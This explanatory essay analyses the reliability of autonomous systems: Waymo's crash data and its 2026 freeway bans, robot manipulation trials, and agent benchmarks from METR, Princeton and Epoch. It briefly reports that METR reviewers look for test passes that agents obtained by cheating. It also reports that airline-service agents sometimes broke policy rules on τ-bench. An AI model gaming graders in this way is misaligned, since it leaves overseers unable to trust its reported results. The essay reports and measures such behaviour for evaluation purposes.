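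The comparison with human drivers has other limits. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so crash data from older miles may not reflect the safety of its current cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging Waymo's effect on overall road safety, but not for a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober, attentive driver.

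### Tesla's 10 million miles

On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not make clear whether that figure includes rides with a human supervisor on board, or test drives from before paid rides began. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include only driving without a human driver, so the two totals may not be comparable.

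Even if all of Tesla's miles were driverless, they would be less than 4% of Waymo's and too few to show much about serious crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, people would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, so a car no safer than people would have a 12% chance of having none. Injury crashes would be more informative, because people would have about 38 over the same distance. Tesla would need to publish its driverless mileage and crashes separately before anyone could make that comparison.

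Tesla had 10 to 12 supervised cars in June 2025 and has since expanded to more than 1,300 cars, according to a tracker that uses public and crowd-sourced data. Some of these are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. This growth is evidence that Tesla can put cars on the road quickly, but it doesn't show how often they crash.

### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Waymo's freeway service had problems within six months of its launch in California. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs.

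Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled the cars in June to repair their software, but kept them running on ordinary streets. This was the company's sixth recall, according to *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026). Waymo told the federal regulator that it was still developing a repair. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

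The problem recurred after the repairs. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo apparently tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, an order it announced six days later. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. The DMV noted that this had continued despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected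 the problem.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's low crash rate and the DMV's finding are compatible. The company's comparison leaves out freeways and ends in June, but including the construction zones would hardly have changed it. Waymo's cars entered the zones thirteen times in a quarter when they drove about 50 million miles, or roughly once per four million miles (the rate per freeway mile was higher, since most of Waymo's driving is on other roads). At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes over those 50 million miles, and an entry that injures nobody would not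 add to that number.

If one of those entries had killed a worker, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The advertised reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore look excellent even when the cars are dangerous in one situation.

Waymo's figures measure average performance, while the DMV was concerned with the worst cases. The DMV based its finding on Waymo's cars entering construction zones again after the company had tried to correct the problem. It did not claim that they do this more often than human drivers, who sometimes do it too.

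Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so a road closure that misleads one car may mislead every car that follows, as probably happened with the three cars on Route 101. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver will often read it correctly.

Remote staff and maps, two of the usual safeguards, probably didn't help much here. A car that drives past a closure sign may not request remote help, and a map doesn't show a closure until someone adds it. Restricting the operating domain did work, because cars that stay off freeways can't enter freeway construction zones. But it also limited the service. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level, a dip that coincided with the first pause.

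Construction zones are a familiar hazard. Waymo knew about the problem by May at the latest and had months to work on it. But closures differ in their signs, cones, lighting and lane layouts, so learning to handle one may not be enough to handle the next. Hutter's simple learner never fails twice on the same kind of situation, which is too optimistic an assumption here unless each variation counts as a separate kind.

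### Which explanation fits the delay?

The long tail of rare situations explains more of the delay than anything else. Cars could drive well in ordinary conditions years before companies could leave them unsupervised, and the failures that stopped Cruise and closed the freeways to Waymo involved unusual situations. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in the sceptical essay, said in early 2025 that the fleet encountered once-in-a-lifetime events every week or month.

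Rare incidents should be more frequent now because Waymo's fleet drives more. Waymo equated its first 220 million driverless miles with more than 250 lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles per lifetime. At the fleet's pace in spring 2026, an event that happens once in such a lifetime would happen somewhere in the fleet more than four times a week. The additional driving also helps the company find rare failures.

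The public also demands that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers, which raises the reliability they need. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

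A rough calculation suggests that this demand accounts for years of the delay but not decades. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's collision rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026, an improvement of about one nine, though changes in where the cars drove may have contributed. In IIHS's study, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is about 0.7 of a nine. At the same pace, going from human-level safety to that result would take about two years, and becoming 100 times as safe as human drivers would take about six.

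Regulation has affected where companies operate more than how long the technology took. California can slow a company down. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo needed the state's approval in August 2026 before it could expand to Sacramento and San Diego. But Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, and Waymo began only limited operation in Austin in 2024. If permission had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have spread through the permissive states years earlier. Phoenix got driverless taxis two years before San Francisco, but it is also an easier city to drive in.

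Cost explains Waymo's slow growth after 2020 better than it explains the long wait before then. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 cars in commercial service. The recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 cars, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. Karpathy argued in 2025 that the company kept its fleet small because the cars were uneconomical. Hubbard's figures suggest that costs are still a problem, since 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger on board. Some of the costs, such as remote staff's wages, come from the long tail.

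Older machine-learning methods probably caused much of the early delay. Google began three years before AlexNet, when computers were still poor at recognising objects in pictures. Better perception did not solve the whole problem. In a 2021 talk that the sceptical essay quotes, Waymo's Drago Anguelov said that recordings of human drivers gave the company plenty of examples of normal driving, but that getting a learned system to cope with situations that had almost no examples was "still an open research problem". Waymo therefore combined learning with expert-written rules.

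If outdated methods were the main cause of the delay, companies should progress much faster now. Waymo's expansion from four cities in 2024 to 15 in 2026 and Tesla's rapid growth both fit this explanation. But both companies had years of driving data and engineering work behind them, so it's unclear how much of their growth came from better methods and how much from experience. A new company that started with today's models and matched Waymo's safety record in two or three years would be much stronger evidence.

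## How reliable are robots at ordinary physical work?

A robot that folds laundry or packs boxes has to touch things constantly, whereas a driverless car mainly has to avoid touching them. Handling objects has turned out to be very hard. The best robots complete tasks they have trained on about nine times in ten, which is one nine of reliability, and they do worse on new tasks and in unfamiliar homes.

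### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving feel easy only because evolution had millions of years to refine them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People also can't describe how they see or grasp things, so programmers couldn't turn these skills into rules.

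Moravec's paradox has only partly held up. Computers beat the world chess champion 18 years before they matched people at recognising photographs, as Moravec would have expected. But that was a decade before they began to prove famous conjectures, and robots now walk well, though they still have trouble handling objects. The supply of training data explains this order better than evolution does. The internet holds vast numbers of pictures and texts, but hardly any record of how hard a hand should pull on a bedsheet.

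### How a robot learns a task

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what it senses into movements. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models*, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the start-up Physical Intelligence. Most of its 5 billion parameters belong to a model that had already learned from images and text. A smaller network, the action expert, uses that model's representation of the scene to produce 50 movement commands at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a newer set based on fresh images.

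Such a model first learns by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and the model learns to predict their movements. A known weakness of imitation is that a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

Practice can correct some of this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence's robots improve after imitation:

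1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. The system uses those estimates to label each action. Suppose the network expected 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects only 80 more. The robot is ten steps ahead of expectations, so the system labels what it did as good. It always labels the operator's corrections as good.
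4. The policy trains on all the attempts, including the failures, together with their labels. When the robot goes to work, its instructions include the label for good actions.

This resembles AlphaZero's loop, but there is no exact simulator, so every attempt takes time on a real robot. Physical Intelligence's robots made 960 attempts at assembling boxes in each round of practice, compared with AlphaZero's millions of games, and people had to judge the results and set up the next attempt.

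### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar places

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making double espressos with a commercial machine. Each task had a time limit, and dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee counted as a failure. After practice, the robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on everything except varied laundry. The team scored that task on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On varied laundry and espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour.

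Halving the failure rate adds 0.3 of a nine, so a team would need three or four such improvements to gain each further nine. Practice works better against a single known fault. One policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. However, the test used one shirt that started flat on the table, and a long tail contains many different faults.

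Physical Intelligence also ran one robot that made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another that folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A robot can run for 13 hours and still make many mistakes. If it started a drink every 200 seconds, the time limit in the tests, and succeeded 90% of the time, it would fail at about 23 of 234 drinks. Amin and colleagues don't report how many interventions per hour the robots needed.

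Five months later, π0.7 matched these specially trained policies without separate practice on each task, partly because its training data included recordings of those policies' attempts. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but 60–80% on tasks that were entirely new or new to a particular robot. They acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a task is new when the dataset is so large.

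In one test, the model had to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Better software alone may therefore not be enough, because people who fold shirts easily by hand also struggled with the robot's two-fingered grippers. The operators would probably have improved with practice, though.

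In September 2026, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran a harder test of how robots perform in unfamiliar places. It rented 30 homes near San Francisco and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, without first collecting any data there. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and put it in a basket. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without a safety intervention, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技. The robots had already trained on all three tasks elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to them.

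The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Because an attempt counts only if the robot finishes the whole task, this rate understates how reliable the robots are at individual movements. If a robot puts away all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy is equally hard, it succeeds with each toy about 96% of the time. But a household wants all the toys put away, and to do that 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with each toy 99.93% of the time.

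Figure and Physical Intelligence both tested their own robots, but *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from Playground, an outside company that evaluates robot software. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model completes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. These figures are apparently so high because they include the failed attempts. Two general language models that control the robot by writing code, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead Playground's overall index, ahead of every model designed for robots.

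Academic results often rest on very few attempts. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that its robot stacked cubes 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler version. Each version made ten attempts, so the difference is three successes. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56%.

### Why legs were easier than hands

Robots learned some physical skills quickly because engineers could train them in simulation. In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions after learning to fly mostly in a simulator. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the part of the company's earlier model that controls the whole body learned entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running at once, and was then transferred directly to real robots. But 爱范儿 notes that for household tasks, the same model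 needed data from the home where it would work.

A simulator for walking has to get only a few things roughly right, chiefly the robot's weight, its motors and the grip of its feet on the floor. Engineers can't measure these perfectly, so they use *domain randomization*, varying them at random between simulated runs. A controller that keeps the robot balanced across all these variations will probably work on the real robot, whose properties are just one more variation. A simulator can also reproduce the robot's joint and tilt sensors well, and it is easy to tell whether the robot fell. If a foot slips a little, the next step can correct for it.

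Handling objects depends on details that are much harder to simulate, such as exactly where a gripper's fingers touch a cup and how slippery the cup is. Cloth bends in countless ways, liquids spill, and Amin and colleagues found that flattened boxes stick together. Randomizing such details in simulation also helps less, because the right action depends on them. A slightly cautious walk works on both dry and slippery floors, but a grip firm enough for a wet bottle may crush a paper cup. Designers would also have to model every kind of object in a home, which is itself an open-world problem.

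Models also fail inside simulators, so transfer from simulation can't be the whole problem. The leading model on the main simulated version of RoboDojo had an average success rate of about 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

Real work adds two difficulties that a short simulated task can leave out. A robot can pick up a towel it drops, but some mistakes, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone. Robots also wear out and overheat. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* that a well-planned movement is useless if the motors get too hot to carry it out.

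### From videos to working shifts

Most people know robots from videos, which are poor evidence of reliability. Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, filmed in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Black (2026) adds in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that someone behind the scenes is usually operating the robots by remote control.

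Working shifts are more informative, especially when companies also report the failures. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes two from November 2026. In the first, the Chinese company AGIBOT put six humanoid robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. They handled 1,730 tasks, or about one every five minutes per robot if all six had worked the whole time. Four finished the shift. Of the other two, one came to a full rubbish bin, couldn't get round it and walked out of the shop, and the other couldn't stock the shelves.

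Two robots therefore dropped out in at most 144 robot-hours, or at least one every 72 robot-hours. That is encouraging in a fairly uncontrolled place like a shop, but it counts only the failures that ended a robot's shift. Staff may have stepped in more often for smaller problems, and Neely gives no figure for that.

In the second shift, two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions. The company declined to say how many parts they sorted. By the rule of three, 16 robot-hours without a malfunction rule out only malfunction rates above about one every five robot-hours. A factory that runs continuously would need a much longer record before it could leave the robots unsupervised.

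Companies could answer much of this question by publishing how many times per hour people have to intervene, as driverless-car companies do for remote help in California. O'Shei warns that the hours a robot is switched on often include many in which people had to intervene or reset it. AGIBOT, which says it has made 20,000 robots, now proposes to measure a fleet by multiplying the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a person's. This would be a better measure than the number of robots shipped, though a company could still improve its score by choosing easy tasks for the comparison with people.

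Carmakers are still testing humanoid robots. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding its trials at plants in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Leipzig. Black expects better information from Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker that went public in November 2026 and must now report to investors every quarter.

### One jump or many refinements?

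Some developers expect larger shared datasets to do for robots what internet text did for language models. The best evidence for this view is Figure's test, in which pre-training on the company's recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate in the 30 homes from 9% to 56% with the same task data. Figure says it now gathers about 35 minutes of such recordings every second. Ai and colleagues found that variety matters as well as quantity. Removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

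Playground also sees rapid progress. For two years, the odds that the leading model would outscore Physical Intelligence's 2024 model on the same benchmark doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. If this continues for a year, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. But the faster trend covers less than three months, and most of it comes from two models released eight days apart. Both models are better at controlling robots than would be expected from their coding scores, and Playground suspects that AI companies have been training them specifically for robot use. If that training resembled the benchmarks, the scores may overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

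Others expect that robots will have to be refined at length for each workplace. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that advanced systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can perform complex tasks from their training data but are very likely to fail at anything outside it. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics rejects the idea that more data will solve this, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robots.

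Physical Intelligence is more optimistic about shared data, but its business also depends on local refinement. In *π0.5* (2025), the company said the biggest challenge in robotics was generalizing to new settings and objects. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), it announced a service that lets customers upload their own data and adapt its models to their robots. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion.

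The two views are compatible if shared data provides the first nine and local practice the later ones. In homes it had never seen, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Figure's previous model had reached in a single home it had trained in, using half as much data for the tasks. For a company with thousands of customers, that greatly reduces the amount of data to collect. But going from 9% to 56% success only halves the failure rate, which is again about 0.3 of a nine. Even Playground's fast forecast ends at one nine.

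Factories should therefore get dependable robots before homes do. A factory can keep its parts in the same place, repeat one task thousands of times and fence off the robot, much as Waymo chooses where its cars drive. A household can't do this. A robot that did ten chores a day with 90% reliability would fail about once a day. To fail only about once every hundred days, it would need 99.9% reliability, which is hard to reach when every home arranges its objects differently.

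## Are software agents becoming reliable as fast as they become capable?

Software agents avoid most of what makes robots hard to build. They work with code, files and web pages, which developers can copy exactly, and a failed attempt usually wastes only computing time. But agents can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. In early 2026, a leading agent could do about half of the programming tasks that take an expert 12 hours, but it succeeded four times out of five only on tasks that take an expert about an hour.

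### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the method behind such figures:

1. People attempt each task against the clock. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
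2. Each agent makes about six attempts at every task. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the agent got by cheating.
3. For each agent, METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of success.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is therefore *h*. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter.

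A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could finish in that time. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything that a colleague who knows the project does in two hours.

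The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's current set has 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. METR has times from people who successfully completed the task for only five of these, and relies on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

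### The price of going from 50% to 80%

In February 2026, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the tasks it could manage by a factor of about 14.

METR gives no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require a very large set of mostly very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. If one task in a hundred were faulty, even a perfect agent could appear only 99% reliable. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and METR has only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

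The constant failure rate that Toby Ord proposed in 2025 offers a way to fill the gap. Under this *half-life model*, an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive sample decays:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for any success rate *p*, solve for *t*:

horizon at *p* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*)

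The 80% horizon is then 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of it. For Claude Opus 4.6 the two curves give very different answers, although both start from 14.5 hours:

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds | 13 minutes |

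The last two figures in the logistic column come from extending the curve through METR's two published points. The nine-second figure can't be taken literally, since almost no useful task is that short and the model can plainly do some longer tasks dependably. But the listed 80% horizon is less than a quarter of what a constant failure rate predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a year older, the prediction was much closer, at 19 minutes against a listed 15.

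### Why a constant failure rate doesn't fit

Some two-hour tasks are harder for an agent than others, but the half-life model treats them all as equally hard. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes on the current task set). GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

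So most of GPT-5's failures on those tasks happened because some tasks required something it couldn't do, and repeating them didn't help. Fewer were random errors that could have happened at any minute.

A simple example shows how this widens the gap between the two horizons. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are beyond an agent and that the half-life model holds for the other 85%. Its overall success rate is about 85% on the shortest tasks, so it falls to 80% after a small increase in task length but reaches 50% only on much longer tasks. The 50% horizon is nearly nine times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about three times in the pure half-life model. The agent has no 99% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 85%.

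The choice of curve also explains some of the mismatch. METR examined its assumptions in a March 2026 note, after finding a mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. The correction lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also points out that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

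An agent's 50% horizon, the headline figure, can fall when the agent becomes more reliable at easy work. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, although it had actually failed some, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If one method made both changes in full, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be only about four times its 80% horizon, not far from the ratio in the half-life model. The factor of 14 is therefore probably too high, but we can't tell by how much from the two published figures.

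### Is the gap closing?

Taken at face value, METR's figures suggest that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

That comparison is weak evidence, because METR fits a separate slope to each model and the slopes are noisy. In its March note, METR also fitted a version with one slope for all models, which forces the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to be the same for every model. This version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than any of the others. The data therefore give no good reason to think that newer agents are steadier or more erratic than older ones, relative to what they can do half the time. METR reports that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same at higher reliability levels.

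If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, the ratio between them stays constant. On its current task set, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, if the 50% horizon is 14 times the 80% horizon, agents will need about 16 months to reach 80% success on tasks of the length they now complete half the time. If the true multiple is four, they will need about nine months.

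The same arithmetic shows how long each additional nine of reliability takes. For a task of fixed length that an agent already completes most of the time, cutting the failure rate tenfold requires a horizon ten times as long under the half-life model, which takes about 14 months. Under the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, it requires a horizon 78 times as long, which takes about 27 months. Under either model, each further nine takes the same amount of time for as long as the trend lasts, as Karpathy described, so an agent that needs three or four nines will reach them years after its first good demonstration.

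The trend depends on how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

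One analysis found that tasks get harder for an AI fairly steadily as they get longer over most of the range, but that a 30-minute task is on average little harder than a 2-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did on every measure they used. Their estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. The different methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the figures for Opus 4.6 change little. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

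In the flat stretch, where difficulty barely changes with task length, a slight error in estimating an agent's ability shifts its horizon by many minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes lies in the middle of that stretch, which is one more reason to distrust the comparison of its ratio with Opus 4.6's. Nguyen and Fithian add that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than any in the current set, and that METR's straight-line method would not detect it.

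### Succeeding eight times in a row

A company that hands a job to an agent usually wants it done every day, so it cares about pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts in a row succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With a 99% success rate, the chance is 92%. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, the agent needs to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

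These figures assume that all tasks are alike. GPT-5's results near its horizon show how much this assumption matters. The table compares an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task with one that always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest.

| | One attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
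| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Thirds, like GPT-5 | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The second agent gains less from repeated attempts but is far easier to use. A firm can find out which tasks it always gets right, give it those and keep the others for people. Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of repeated attempts in METR's data are likewise all passes or all failures. However, METR's tasks run from a few seconds to more than a day, so many are trivial or hopeless for any one model. A larger share of the results would vary if the tasks were closer to the model's limits.

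### Two years of models on the same tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the models that solved famous mathematical problems later that year.

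Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer-service worker who talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

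They divided reliability into four parts and tested each in its own way:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result each time. Every model attempted every task five times under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with changes that shouldn't matter. The team reworded the instructions in five ways, rearranged the data that the tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
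- *Predictability* is whether its confidence is a good guide to its success. After each task, the agent had to rate how sure it was.
- *Safety* is whether it obeys the rules of the job and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Another language model judged this from the record of each attempt.

Over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy rose a great deal, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more because these models have more ways to tackle a task. Many models also did worse when someone merely reworded the request.

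Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were much better *calibrated*. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where an agent serving an airline's customers had to verify their identity, charge the right amount, make only authorised changes and refuse requests to get round the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

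Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. That is sensible, but their headline finding therefore excludes one of the areas that improved most.

The way they score consistency also makes progress hard to see. For each task, they calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. A success rate of 90% on a task scores 0.64, exactly the same as a success rate of 10%. As a model learns a task, its consistency first falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1. A more capable model that turns impossible tasks into occasional successes can therefore lose consistency while failing less often. For someone who has to deal with the failures, the second fact matters more.

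This score makes up only a third of the consistency measure. The rest depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money each time. An auditor may care about those differences, but a customer has no reason to mind if the agent reaches the right refund through different steps.

Reliability needs separate study as long as agents make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that got everything right would be perfectly reliable, but they argue that no real agent is close to that. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ as much in usefulness as the two in the table above.

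The study also covers only two tests, one with just 26 tasks. It runs each test with a single piece of agent software, and neither piece is a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. Where it could, the team set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, which may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The finding of small gains applies best to general assistant work with models up to mid-2026, and is weaker evidence about programming, which METR measures.

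How much reliability matters depends on who sees the result first. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, which helps explain why AI coding assistants spread so widely. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no reviewer, so the customer is the first to discover a mistake.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a program can grade the result. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

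In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on messier work, giving them 11 tasks of the kind its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart list the areas as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each made one attempt at each task, without human help.

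Epoch turned the standards it uses for employees into a list of requirements for each task and marked the results against that list. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

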